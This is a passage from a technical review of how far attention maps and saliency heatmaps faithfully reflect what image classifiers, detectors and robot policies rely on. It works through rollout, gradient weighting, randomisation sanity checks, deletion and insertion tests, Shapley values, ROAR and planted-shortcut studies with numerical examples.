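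Attention maps also differ between layers and heads. *Gaze Prompts* found that attention in the early layers of π0 was close to uniform, while from layer 14 of 18 onwards it concentrated on attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much attention largely regardless of their content. It therefore averaged layers 8 to 13, where attention depended most clearly on the instruction. It chose this range using the original policy and used the same range for every method it compared, which makes the comparison fairer. But the other layers also contributed to the robot's actions, and selecting the layers with the most sensible maps favours plausibility.

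*Action QFormer* (2026) found that some heads within one policy concentrated on the target object, while others had shifted to irrelevant regions during training. Averaging over heads mixes the two and weights every head equally, even if one has almost no effect on the later layers.

### Residual connections and mixed tokens

Even a perfect picture of one layer would leave out most of the network. A transformer adds a layer's attention output to the token's existing vector through a residual connection. If the action token in the example had a value of 10, adding the attention output of 0.4 makes it 10.4. The map shows how the layer produced the 0.4 but omits the 10. A small feed-forward network then transforms the token, and later layers may amplify the 0.4 or cancel it.

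Attention also mixes information between patches, so after the first layer a patch token contains information from other patches as well as its own. A token that started as a piece of table may carry a lot of information about the mug, but the software still draws its attention weight over the table.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how quickly this makes attention weights unreliable. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. Then they blanked out each word in turn and compared the change in the prediction with the attention the word received. The rank correlation between the two was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

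Their main remedy was attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input. It averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

rollout = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains the multiplication as a sum over paths. Suppose that in the first layer, a table token gives 0.8 of its attention to a mug token and 0.2 to itself, while the mug token and an action token attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the action token gives 0.9 of its attention to the table token and 0.1 to the mug token. The last layer's attention map shows the table as nine times as important as the mug.

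Rollout halves the second-layer weights to 0.45 for the table and 0.05 for the mug, and assigns the other 0.5 to the action token itself. In the first layer, the table token's weights become 0.4 for the mug and 0.6 for itself. The mug contributes 0.05 to the action token directly and 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 through the table token, for a total of 0.23. The table's total is 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, so the two patches now look almost equally important.

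In Abnar and Zuidema's verb task, rollout raised the correlation in the last layer from 0.29 to 0.71. Neither rollout nor the raw weights were much use for a model that judged whether sentences were positive or negative, where the correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for the raw weights.

Rollout accounts only crudely for residual connections and for mixing in earlier layers. It assumes that the residual connection always carries half of the information, whatever the sizes of the vectors. It also leaves out the values, so the background in the three-token example would still dominate. Chefer and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that rollout gives the same map for every class a classifier could choose. On a robot, two numbers computed from the same action token would get identical maps, even if one depended on the mug and the other on the gripper.

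### Weighting attention by its effect on the output

Gradients can supply the missing link to a particular output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by the slope of the chosen output y with respect to that weight. They set negative products to zero, average over the heads, and build up a relevance matrix R layer by layer:

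Ā = average over heads of (∂y/∂A × A)⁺

R ← R + ĀR

The multiplication in the first line is cell by cell, and the raised plus sign means that negative numbers become zero. R starts as the identity matrix. In the second line, the R term by itself accounts for the residual connection, and ĀR accounts for earlier mixing, much as in rollout. Further rules cover networks with attention from one group of tokens to another, such as from action tokens to image patches.

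In the three-token example, the slope of the output with respect to each weight is the token's value. Multiplying each weight by its slope gives 0.8 × 0 = 0 for the background, 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 for the object and 0.05 × (−4) = −0.2 for the gripper. Setting the negative product to zero leaves only the object. The method correctly removes the background, but it also removes the gripper, which lowered the output. Grad-CAM has the same fault, and the remedy is to make a second map for −y.

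Weighting by gradients accounts for things the attention weights omit, namely the values and everything that later layers do with them. It also gives little influence to heads that barely affect the output, which is why Chefer and colleagues preferred it to a plain average. The map still doesn't explain why the object got a weight of 0.15, because the method takes the attention weights as given. And since a gradient describes the effect of small changes, it can't be used to predict that deleting the background would raise the output to 2.0.

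The evidence that these maps are more faithful comes mainly from image classifiers. In their 2020 paper, Chefer and colleagues tested an earlier version that replaced the attention weight in the product with a relevance score passed back through the network. They removed pixels in the order of importance given by each map and averaged the classifier's accuracy over the removals. A lower average is better because it means the classifier needed the pixels that were removed first. The average was 24.0% for the last layer's attention, 20.1% for rollout and 17.0% for their method. Their method still reached 18.2% when they replaced the gradients with attention weights, so the gradients account for only part of the improvement.

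### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about attention maps began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which studied language models simpler than today's transformers. These were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions and then apply one attention layer. Jain and Wallace argued that if the attention weights explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

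One study compared attention with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 for film reviews and was about 0.1 for a task that separated posts about hockey from posts about baseball.

Gradients aren't ground truth, as Jain and Wallace acknowledged. Noise from many irrelevant words could also lower the correlation, but noise alone wouldn't explain why gradients and leaving words out agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either. The correlation for film reviews also rose to about 0.65 when Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processed each word separately. This suggests that the correlation was low because the recurrent network attends to vectors that already contain information from the whole review,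 while the map shows each weight on a single word. Deep layers of a transformer have the same problem, so this part of the argument applies to robots too.

The second test is less convincing. Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for very different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction. In one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste", but another set of weights highlighted "was" and the prediction stayed the same. They concluded that highlighting "waste" as the reason was misleading.

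The three-token example shows why this doesn't follow. Weights of 0, 0.55 and 0.45 also give an output of 0.4 (2.2 − 1.8), though they are far from 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Many combinations of weights can give the same output, so the existence of this one doesn't show how the network got its 0.4.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made a similar objection. They accepted the correlation results but argued that attention weights shouldn't be treated as free to take any value, because trained parts of the network compute them. A fair alternative would be a complete network that makes the same predictions as the original but produces different attention weights for every text.

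They also tested whether the tasks required attention. With all weights set equal, the score on a news task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, where 1 is perfect. On a task that identified diabetes patients from hospital records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Rearranging the weights on the news task therefore proves little, because the network scored almost as well with equal weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to imitate the original network's predictions while using different attention weights, and partly succeeded. On film reviews, one such network scored 0.906, about the same as the original's 0.902, although its attention was very different. An engineer therefore can't assume that two networks with the same behaviour have similar attention maps, though each map might still be faithful to its own network.

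Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test passed the attention weights to a simpler network that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to produce different ones. The original weights clearly mark useful words. But the test shows only that a second network can use those words, not that the first one relied on them, so it is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it may seem. They concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

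### Learning which heads predict an effect

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, turned the dispute into a prediction problem. Their method, AT2, gives each attention head a coefficient and learns from experiments how far to rely on it:

score of a source = sum over all heads of (coefficient × attention to that source)

A source is a part of the text, such as a word or a sentence. To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the language model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples, masking a random subset of the sources each time, half of them on average. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how the masking changed the probability of the model's answer. This takes about 64,000 runs, but afterwards the method can score a new example from its attention weights alone.

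AT2 predicted the effects of masking better than gradients or a plain average over heads. The plain average did much worse than AT2 on Phi-3.5-mini, one of the language models. AT2 did about as well as methods that repeat the masking experiment for every new example. Coefficients learned from general examples worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. So attention weights contain information about what influences an output, but an engineer can't tell which heads contain it without intervening on the model.

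AT2's scores depend on the intervention it learned from. Masking a source stops all tokens from attending to it, and the softmax redistributes its weight, as happened when the engineer deleted the background token. Coefficients fitted to masking should give the background token a large negative score, because removing it raises the output from 0.4 to 2.0. If the experiments had set values to zero instead, the correct score would have been 0.

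Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested only language models. To use AT2 on a robot arm, an engineer would have to choose a number to explain, such as the sideways movement, and run the policy on thousands of recorded scenes with random patches masked. That could be worthwhile for a map that updates continuously while the arm moves. For a single failed grasp, masking patches in that one scene and recording how the action changes would take less work.

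## Does a heatmap depend on what the network has learned?

A network that recognises mugs and an untrained copy of it differ only in their weights. If swapping one for the other hardly changes the heatmap on a mug's handle, the map can't be explaining anything the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and some popular methods did badly.

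### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces learned weights with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. They randomised its weights in 17 steps, from the output back towards the input, and computed a new heatmap after each step. In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the others unchanged. They also tested smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

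The new maps were compared with the original using four measures. Two were rank correlations of the pixels' scores, one keeping the scores' signs and one ignoring them. The third, structural similarity (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two maps. The fourth compares histograms of gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed a great deal when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. In one example, the guided backpropagation map for a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays was virtually indistinguishable from the map for the same network with random weights.

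Grad-CAM's good result is less clear on SSIM, where its scores for Inception v3 were as high as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because any two maps of smooth blobs look fairly similar.

Integrated gradients gave mixed results. A viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several layers had been randomised, and the rank correlation stayed high if signs were ignored. With signs included, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) traced this to a step in which the method multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. That difference comes from the image alone, so the bird appears on the map whatever the weights are. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third randomised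 layer onwards, and SSIM was about half as high. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend drawing the map with and without the multiplication to see how much of the pattern comes from the image.

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training pictures, but did no better than chance on new ones. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM gave clearly different maps for these networks than for networks trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but still marked most of a digit as positive evidence. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake the integrated gradients maps of a network trained on shuffled labels for legitimate ones.

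"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no neural network or training, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. In a photograph of a mug, it would mark the rim and the handle, which might satisfy an engineer who expects the handle to matter.

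### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why these maps change little when the network's weights are randomized. It proves that in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class the engineer asks about. The plain gradient of the same network is random noise.

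For example, suppose a patch of the image has two pixels with values (1, 0), and the network has four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A filter responds only if its dot product with the patch is positive, so only the first two respond. The network contains two copies of each filter, one with an output weight of +1 and one with an output weight of −1.

The plain gradient adds up all the responding filters with their weights, and the copies cancel:

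(1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 0)

Guided backpropagation discards the copies with negative weights and adds up the rest:

(1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0)

The result is the original patch, twice as bright, although the network has learned nothing. In a real random network the plain gradient doesn't cancel exactly, which leaves the noise. Nie and colleagues calculated that about a thousand filters are enough for a close match when each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. Trained filters are no longer random, so a trained network's map recovers the image without some of the background.

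Other methods that alter the backward pass have a similar fault. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) examined eight of them in *When Explanations Lie* and found that only DeepLIFT's maps depended on the weights in the later layers. This is a serious limitation because the later layers combine the detected patterns into a decision. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more charitably, as representing the input information that the network used rather than scoring the pixels. Even under that interpretation, an engineer would be wrong to read red as "important".

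### The choice of test images

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of test images had determined the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network's map may show the digit because the map copies the picture, and a trained network's map should show it because only the digit matters. The two maps then look alike even if the method works. Photographs with one centred object may cause the same problem.

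Yona and Greenfeld therefore made composite images in which only part of the picture was relevant. In one set, some of the digits appeared with a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another set, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object that came from the first of two groups. It was right about 77% of the time. The random networks' maps covered both objects, while the trained networks' maps highlighted only the relevant one. This was true of both guided backpropagation and plain gradients, so both methods passed the test.

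The evidence consists mainly of example maps, but it fits Nie and colleagues' explanation. If guided backpropagation redraws the parts of the image that the trained filters respond to, it can leave out a baboon that the network has learned to ignore. Its maps therefore depend partly on training. The X-ray result still stands, though, so an engineer can't use guided backpropagation to tell a trained network from a random one on that kind of image. A robot's view of a cluttered table is more like the composite images, and a close-up of a single mug is more like the digits.

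Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to help anyone choose between methods.

### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

A useless method can easily pass a randomization check. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that maps of pure random noise get some of the best possible scores. SSIM depends on how much two maps vary together, and independent samples of noise don't. Plain gradient maps are noisy, so part of their good result may come from the noise. Binder and colleagues also tested methods by blurring image regions in the order given by each map and measuring the effect on the output. On that test, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients.

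A faithful map can also do badly on a randomisation test. Suppose a network's early layers don't respond to a patch of bare table. Randomising the later layers can't make the output depend on that patch, so a faithful map should leave it dark before and after the change. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, a convolutional network that has residual connections, as transformers do. They found that its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. Since the network still behaved much as before, its maps should have stayed similar too.

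*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the two randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. Even "necessary" seems too strong when only some of the layers are random, given Binder and colleagues' results.

### Object detectors

Robots usually have to find objects as well as name them. An object detector does both by drawing a labelled box around each object. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the tests on three detectors trained on everyday photographs. For each detection, they made one map to explain the label and others to explain the coordinates of the box, such as the position of its left edge. They then judged by eye how the maps changed when all the weights were random. Their scores could reach 7, and a higher score means that the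 map was more sensitive to the weights:

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Typical fault with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | None of those scored |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 | Sharp edges, as from an edge detector |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 | A checkerboard pattern |

Adding SmoothGrad to either method did not change the scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the quality of an explanation depends more on the detector than on the method.

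Part of this result has a simpler explanation, which is that EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and becomes the plain gradient. Its score of 7 is therefore not evidence in favour of guided backpropagation. The study also used only 15 images and reports its findings inconsistently. In the results section, every method passes the weight test, but according to the conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests.

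For the label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a fourth detector, another version of SSD, on a collection of marine debris images, with random labels and with noise added to the correct boxes. All its maps differed from those of a properly trained detector, but for some objects they differed only in strength and texture. In the three examples printed for integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, the largest values in the two detectors' maps differed by a factor of more than a trillion. Rescaling every map to the same range would hide that difference.

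The work is too small to rank detectors, but it found that a method that responded to the weights of one detector barely responded to those of another. This is a good reason to repeat the test on the detector that a robot actually uses.

### Vision transformers

Replacing a network's weights with random ones can change an attention map only if some of those weights are in or before the layer the map comes from. An attention map from layer 10 depends only on the image and on the network up to that layer, so randomising all the later layers would ruin the output but leave the map unchanged. If an engineer randomised only the part of a robot policy that turns visual information into movements, the arm would move erratically, but the attention maps of its vision encoder would stay the same.

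*Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that randomising the attention layers of the DeiT-small network, starting from the top, destroyed the maps. This is to be expected, because the randomised weights produce the maps. The result doesn't show that the maps reflect how the network used the information afterwards.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports more detailed results on a medical-image transformer. It compared maps before and after full randomisation by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional to each other. Integrated gradients changed the most, with a similarity of 0.628. For the model's own built-in map, the top 10% of patches before and after randomisation had an overlap of only 0.109, when chance would give 0.10. Its cosine similarity was still 0.963, which by itself would look like a clear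 failure.

This can happen because cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose scores are nearly uniform. For example, three patches might score 10, 11 and 9 before randomisation and 10, 9 and 11 afterwards. The order of importance has reversed, yet the cosine similarity is 298/302, or about 0.99. A version of attention rollout that uses gradients also had a similarity close to 1 in the same tests, although its ranking of patches got worse too, so whether these methods pass depends largely on the measure used.

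*Playing the network backward* (2026) found a similar conflict on the transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional network VGG-16. The methods it tested included LIME and KernelSHAP, which divide the image into patches of similar colour and estimate the effect of switching patches off. With random weights, the pixel rankings in their maps had little in common with those in the original maps, but the maps' histograms of gradients still had a correlation of about 0.86 with the originals. The patches come from the image, so their outlines stay in the map whatever the network does.

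Some recent papers still judge the test by eye. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports that its maps for ViT-B/16 "change visibly" as more weights become random, and takes this as a sign that they depend on learned weights. The inference is reasonable but limited, because maps of pure noise would also change visibly. All of these transformers classify images, so the results may not carry over to a policy that moves a robot arm.

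### Adding the same amount to every score

Plain gradients usually do well in randomisation tests, but they have a weakness that the tests don't detect. The softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that adding the same function of the image, g(x), to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each score.

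Suppose a network has two classes and two input pixels, h on the handle and t on the table:

mug score = 3h

bowl score = h

If both pixels are 1, the scores are 3 and 1, and the softmax gives "mug" a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. Now add g = 10t to both scores:

mug score = 3h + 10t

bowl score = h + 10t

The scores are now 13 and 11. They still differ by 2, so the probability is still 0.88, and the two networks also agree on every other image. But the gradient of the mug score, which was 3 at the handle and 0 at the table, is now 3 at the handle and 10 at the table, so the heatmap mainly highlights the table. If g = −3h instead, the mug score is always 0 and its heatmap is blank, although the network recognises mugs just as well as before.

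The difference between the "mug" and "bowl" scores has a gradient of 2 at the handle and 0 at the table in all three versions. An engineer can therefore avoid the problem by mapping the gradient of this difference to examine why the network preferred "mug" to "bowl". Mapping the gradient of the probability also works, though that gradient becomes tiny when the network is almost certain.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered version of the network VGG19 that gives the same probabilities as the original. For a photograph with a football, the altered network's Grad-CAM map of the raw score highlights the upper left corner, while its map of the probability is unchanged. More generally, developers can train models to produce misleading heatmaps with little effect on their predictions.

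The weakness could matter even if nobody has tampered with the network. Standard training for classification rewards good probabilities and doesn't directly restrict g, so it is puzzling that real gradient maps pick out objects at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that the scores also contain information about what typical images of each class look like. When they trained a network in a way that made this information more accurate, its gradient maps became more structured, although its accuracy on a set of 100 classes fell from 78% to 72%. If they are right, a handle may light up because mugs usually have handles, even when the network uses something else to tell mugs from bowls.

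The argument applies wherever a robot uses a softmax to choose between options, such as object labels or candidate paths. It doesn't apply to a steering angle or a gripper position, because adding anything to those numbers changes what the robot does.

### Changes to the input

A heatmap may also change when the input changes in a way that shouldn't matter. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They made a second network for the same digits with the values shifted to run from −1 to 0, and adjusted the constants in its first layer to cancel the shift. Both networks have the same weights and give the same answer for every digit.

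A black pixel with a weight of 2 contributes 2 × 0 = 0 in the first network. In the second it contributes 2 × (−1) = −2, and the adjusted constant adds 2, so the total is again 0. The slope is 2 in both networks, so plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps. But a method that multiplies the slope by the pixel value gives this pixel 0 in the first network and −2 in the second, so part of the black background appears as evidence against the digit in the second map.

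Integrated gradients changed when the baseline was all zeros but not when it was a black image. Zero means black in the first network and white in the second, so the two maps with a zero baseline compare the digit with different images. Kindermans and colleagues could also make the map change with a black baseline by shifting the input by a checkered pattern instead of a single number. Applying the same shift to the baseline would solve the problem in both cases. An engineer using integrated gradients on a robot should check what color zero represents after preprocessing, since software often subtracts an average from camera images before they reach the network.

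In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) changed the images themselves, but too slightly for a person to notice. They took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and moved every pixel up or down at random by 8 brightness levels. With each of three methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT), fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. Changes designed to disrupt the map had a much larger effect, and in one picture moved the highlighted area from a lorry to a cloud above it. The network's answer stayed the same each time. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three to disrupt.

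Overlap between top pixels understates how similar two maps of scattered dots are, because a dot that moves by one pixel counts as a complete miss. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes had little effect on the overall shape of the maps. For a robot with a slightly noisy camera, the general location of the red area is therefore more informative than the exact pixels.

Ghorbani and colleagues also noted that an unstable map isn't necessarily wrong. The slopes themselves may differ between two images that look the same, in which case both maps are accurate and the network's sensitivity changes abruptly between the images.

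## How can a heatmap be tested against the model's behaviour?

Randomisation tests can show that a heatmap depends on a network's weights, but a map can pass them and still highlight the wrong part of the image. Checking whether it highlights what the output depended on requires comparing it with the model's behaviour, which many researchers don't do. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of about 300 papers that proposed explanation methods, a third of which offered only anecdotal evidence. The available tests vary a lot in strength, and the easiest ones are the weakest.

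### Overlap with an object mask

The weakest common test compares the heatmap with a mask or box drawn by a person around the relevant object. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) add up the map's values inside the box and divide by the total for the whole image. If the values inside a mug's box add up to 6 and the whole map's add up to 20, the score is 0.3. A cruder version, the pointing game, counts a hit when the map's highest value lies inside the box.

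Like any comparison with human labels, both scores measure plausibility. They also depend on the size of the box, so a uniform map scores 0.3 if the box fills 30% of the image.

An engineer can learn something about the model from overlap only if they already know that the map is faithful. Gong and colleagues used overlap in this way with a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. They rewarded the model during training for maps that overlapped with the boxes, and the overlap rose to 30%, compared with 25% for a version trained without this reward. The increase alone proves little, since a model could earn the reward by shifting its attention weights without changing what its answers depend on. But the rewarded model also scored 1.5% higher on average across nine benchmarks, so the reward evidently changed more than the maps, though this doesn't show that the answers now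 depend on the boxed regions.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test blanks out the image's pixels in order, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and plots the model's output against the share of pixels removed. If the map is faithful, the curve should fall quickly. An insertion test adds pixels to a blank image in the same order, and a faithful map should make the curve rise quickly.

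Gong and colleagues ran both tests on 1,000 captioned photographs. They measured how probable the model found its original answer, on a scale where the full photograph scores 100 and a blank image scores 0. These are the results with 15% of the pixels deleted or inserted:

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 82.4 | 2.5 |
| Raw attention | 78.9 | −0.1 |
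| Attention rollout | 71.6 | 0.0 |
| TAM, designed for vision-language models | 79.3 | 23.5 |
| Gong and colleagues' own method | 59.5 | 14.4 |

Attention rollout does better than TAM on the deletion test but far worse on the insertion test. An engineer who ran only one test would wrongly expect the same method to do better on the other.

One problem is that the network was never trained on photographs with blank patches. Training fits its output to ordinary pictures, so its response to a grey square over a mug handle is more or less arbitrary. The network may respond to the square's own sharp edges and corners, so a drop in the mug score could come from the missing handle or the added square. In another set of photographs that Gong and colleagues tested, inserting the top 5% of pixels made the original answer less probable than it was for a blank image, with every method they tried. Those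 pixels can hardly contain less information than a blank image, so the model was probably reacting to the unusual picture.

A simple precaution is to blank random patches of the same size and compare the drops. Inpainting goes further by using a second model to fill the hole with something realistic, such as more table where the handle was, which avoids the artificial edges. But the result then depends on what that model fills in. Given half a mug, it may well draw a new handle, in which case the output stays the same and the engineer wrongly concludes that the handle didn't matter. Inpainting may also remove the handle but leave its shadow. The engineer should therefore look at the filled-in images before trusting the curve.

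### Redundancy and Shapley values

Deletion and insertion can disagree even if every altered image looks perfectly natural. Suppose a network recognises a mug if it detects either the handle or the rim:

f = max(a, b)

Here a is 1 if the handle is visible and 0 if it isn't, and b is defined the same way for the rim. Both are visible, so a = b = 1 and the output is 1. Removing only the handle or only the rim leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough. Removing both changes it to 0.

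A test that removes one part at a time therefore gives the handle and the rim a score of 0 each, although the output depends entirely on the two of them. A test that adds one part at a time to an empty scene gives each a score of 1. Both results are correct, because the first test measures the effect of each part with the other present, and the second measures it with the other absent.

Shapley values average over all such situations. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, gives the formula for the share of member i:

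φᵢ = sum over all groups S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The last bracket is the amount that i adds when it joins group S, v is what a group achieves by itself, and n is the number of members. The factorials give the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In the mug example, the handle raises the output from 0 to 1 in one of the two orders and adds nothing in the other, so its average is 0.5. The rim's average is also 0.5, so the two shares add up to the full output.

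This seems fair, but the average hides something an engineer may need to know. Compare a network that requires both parts, f = min(a, b):

| Score for each part | Either part is enough (max) | Both parts are needed (min) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the full scene | 0 | 1 |
| Add it to an empty scene | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a gripper finger covers the handle, the first network still recognises the mug but the second does not. The two networks have identical Shapley values, but deletion and insertion together distinguish them, so a disagreement between the deletion and insertion results can be informative.

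Shapley values also require a lot of computation. An image of 256 patches has more than 10⁷⁷ possible groups, so software has to estimate the values from a small sample of them. Galinkin notes that the usual approximations assume that the inputs are independent and the model is linear, but neighbouring patches of a photograph are plainly not independent. Each group also leaves out some patches, which the software has to fill in, so the model is again given unfamiliar images.

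### Retraining after removal

ROAR ("remove and retrain") avoids testing a network on unfamiliar images by training a new one on altered images. The researcher computes a heatmap for every picture in the training and test sets, blanks the highest-ranked pixels in each, and trains a new network on the altered training pictures. If the new network is much less accurate than one trained with the same number of random pixels blanked, the heatmaps highlighted pixels that carry information about the answer. Unfamiliar blank patches can't explain the drop, since the new network was trained on pictures that contain them.

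The drawback of retraining is that ROAR no longer tests the original network. If that network recognised mugs only by their handles, though the rim would have served equally well, a faithful map would highlight the handles. But a new network trained on images with the handles blanked out would learn to use the rim and be just as accurate, so the faithful map would fail the test. ROAR measures whether the highlighted pixels are irreplaceable for the task, which depends on the images as well as the network.

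The shape of the blanked area can also reveal the answer. If a map highlights the whole mug, blanking it leaves a mug-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognise. Retraining a large robot policy several times for each map method also takes far more computation than the other tests. ROAR suits a researcher choosing between methods better than an engineer trying to explain one failed grasp.

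### Planting a known shortcut

Researchers can also test a heatmap on a network trained to rely on a cue they chose. They add the cue to the training pictures of one class, check that the trained network relies on it, and see whether the heatmap marks it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. The hand network sorted X-rays into five age groups. In one version of the training data, every X-ray in the "pre-puberty" group carried a hospital tag. Other versions used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background instead. To confirm that a network relied on one of these cues, they added the cue to pictures the network had placed in other groups. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of those pictures then switched to the cue's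 group, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched, whichever cue and group they tested.

The maps were fairly good for an engineer who already suspects the tag. Adebayo and colleagues used structural similarity to compare them with an ideal map that marks only the tag. By their rule of thumb, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 is a weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.75 is strong. On the hand X-rays, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored between 0.65 and 0.67, and guided backpropagation scored 0.81. The ideal map is an approximation, since a network that switches its answer because of a tag may still use the bones a little. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

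The maps also gave false positives. When the normal network, which ignored the tag, received a tagged X-ray, its maps still resembled the ideal map of the tag, with scores from 0.46 to 0.61. Guided backpropagation was the worst in this respect, which is consistent with its tendency to reproduce the input image. A bright tag on the map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag, unless the engineer also removes the tag and checks whether the network's answer changes.

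Adebayo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the maps would alert somebody who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at untagged X-rays. They compared the faulty network's maps of such X-rays with the normal network's maps, and concluded that the methods could not reveal an unknown shortcut because the two sets were too similar. Their figures support this for guided backpropagation, with a similarity of 0.75. For the other three methods the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's own scale, so those maps did differ. It is hard to say how much that means without knowing how far the maps of two normal networks differ from each other.

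*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) addresses the same problem with a measure that works for any type of explanation, and concludes more hopefully that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. But an engineer usually has only one network, with no normal version to compare it with, so a difference between two sets of maps helps her only if the faulty network's maps look wrong on their own.

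A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, comes closer to her situation. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw SmoothGrad maps and some saw no explanation. A third group saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user supplies, and a fourth saw the training pictures that had most influenced the answer. Adebayo and colleagues warned half of the participants about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings for the faulty classifier:

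| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

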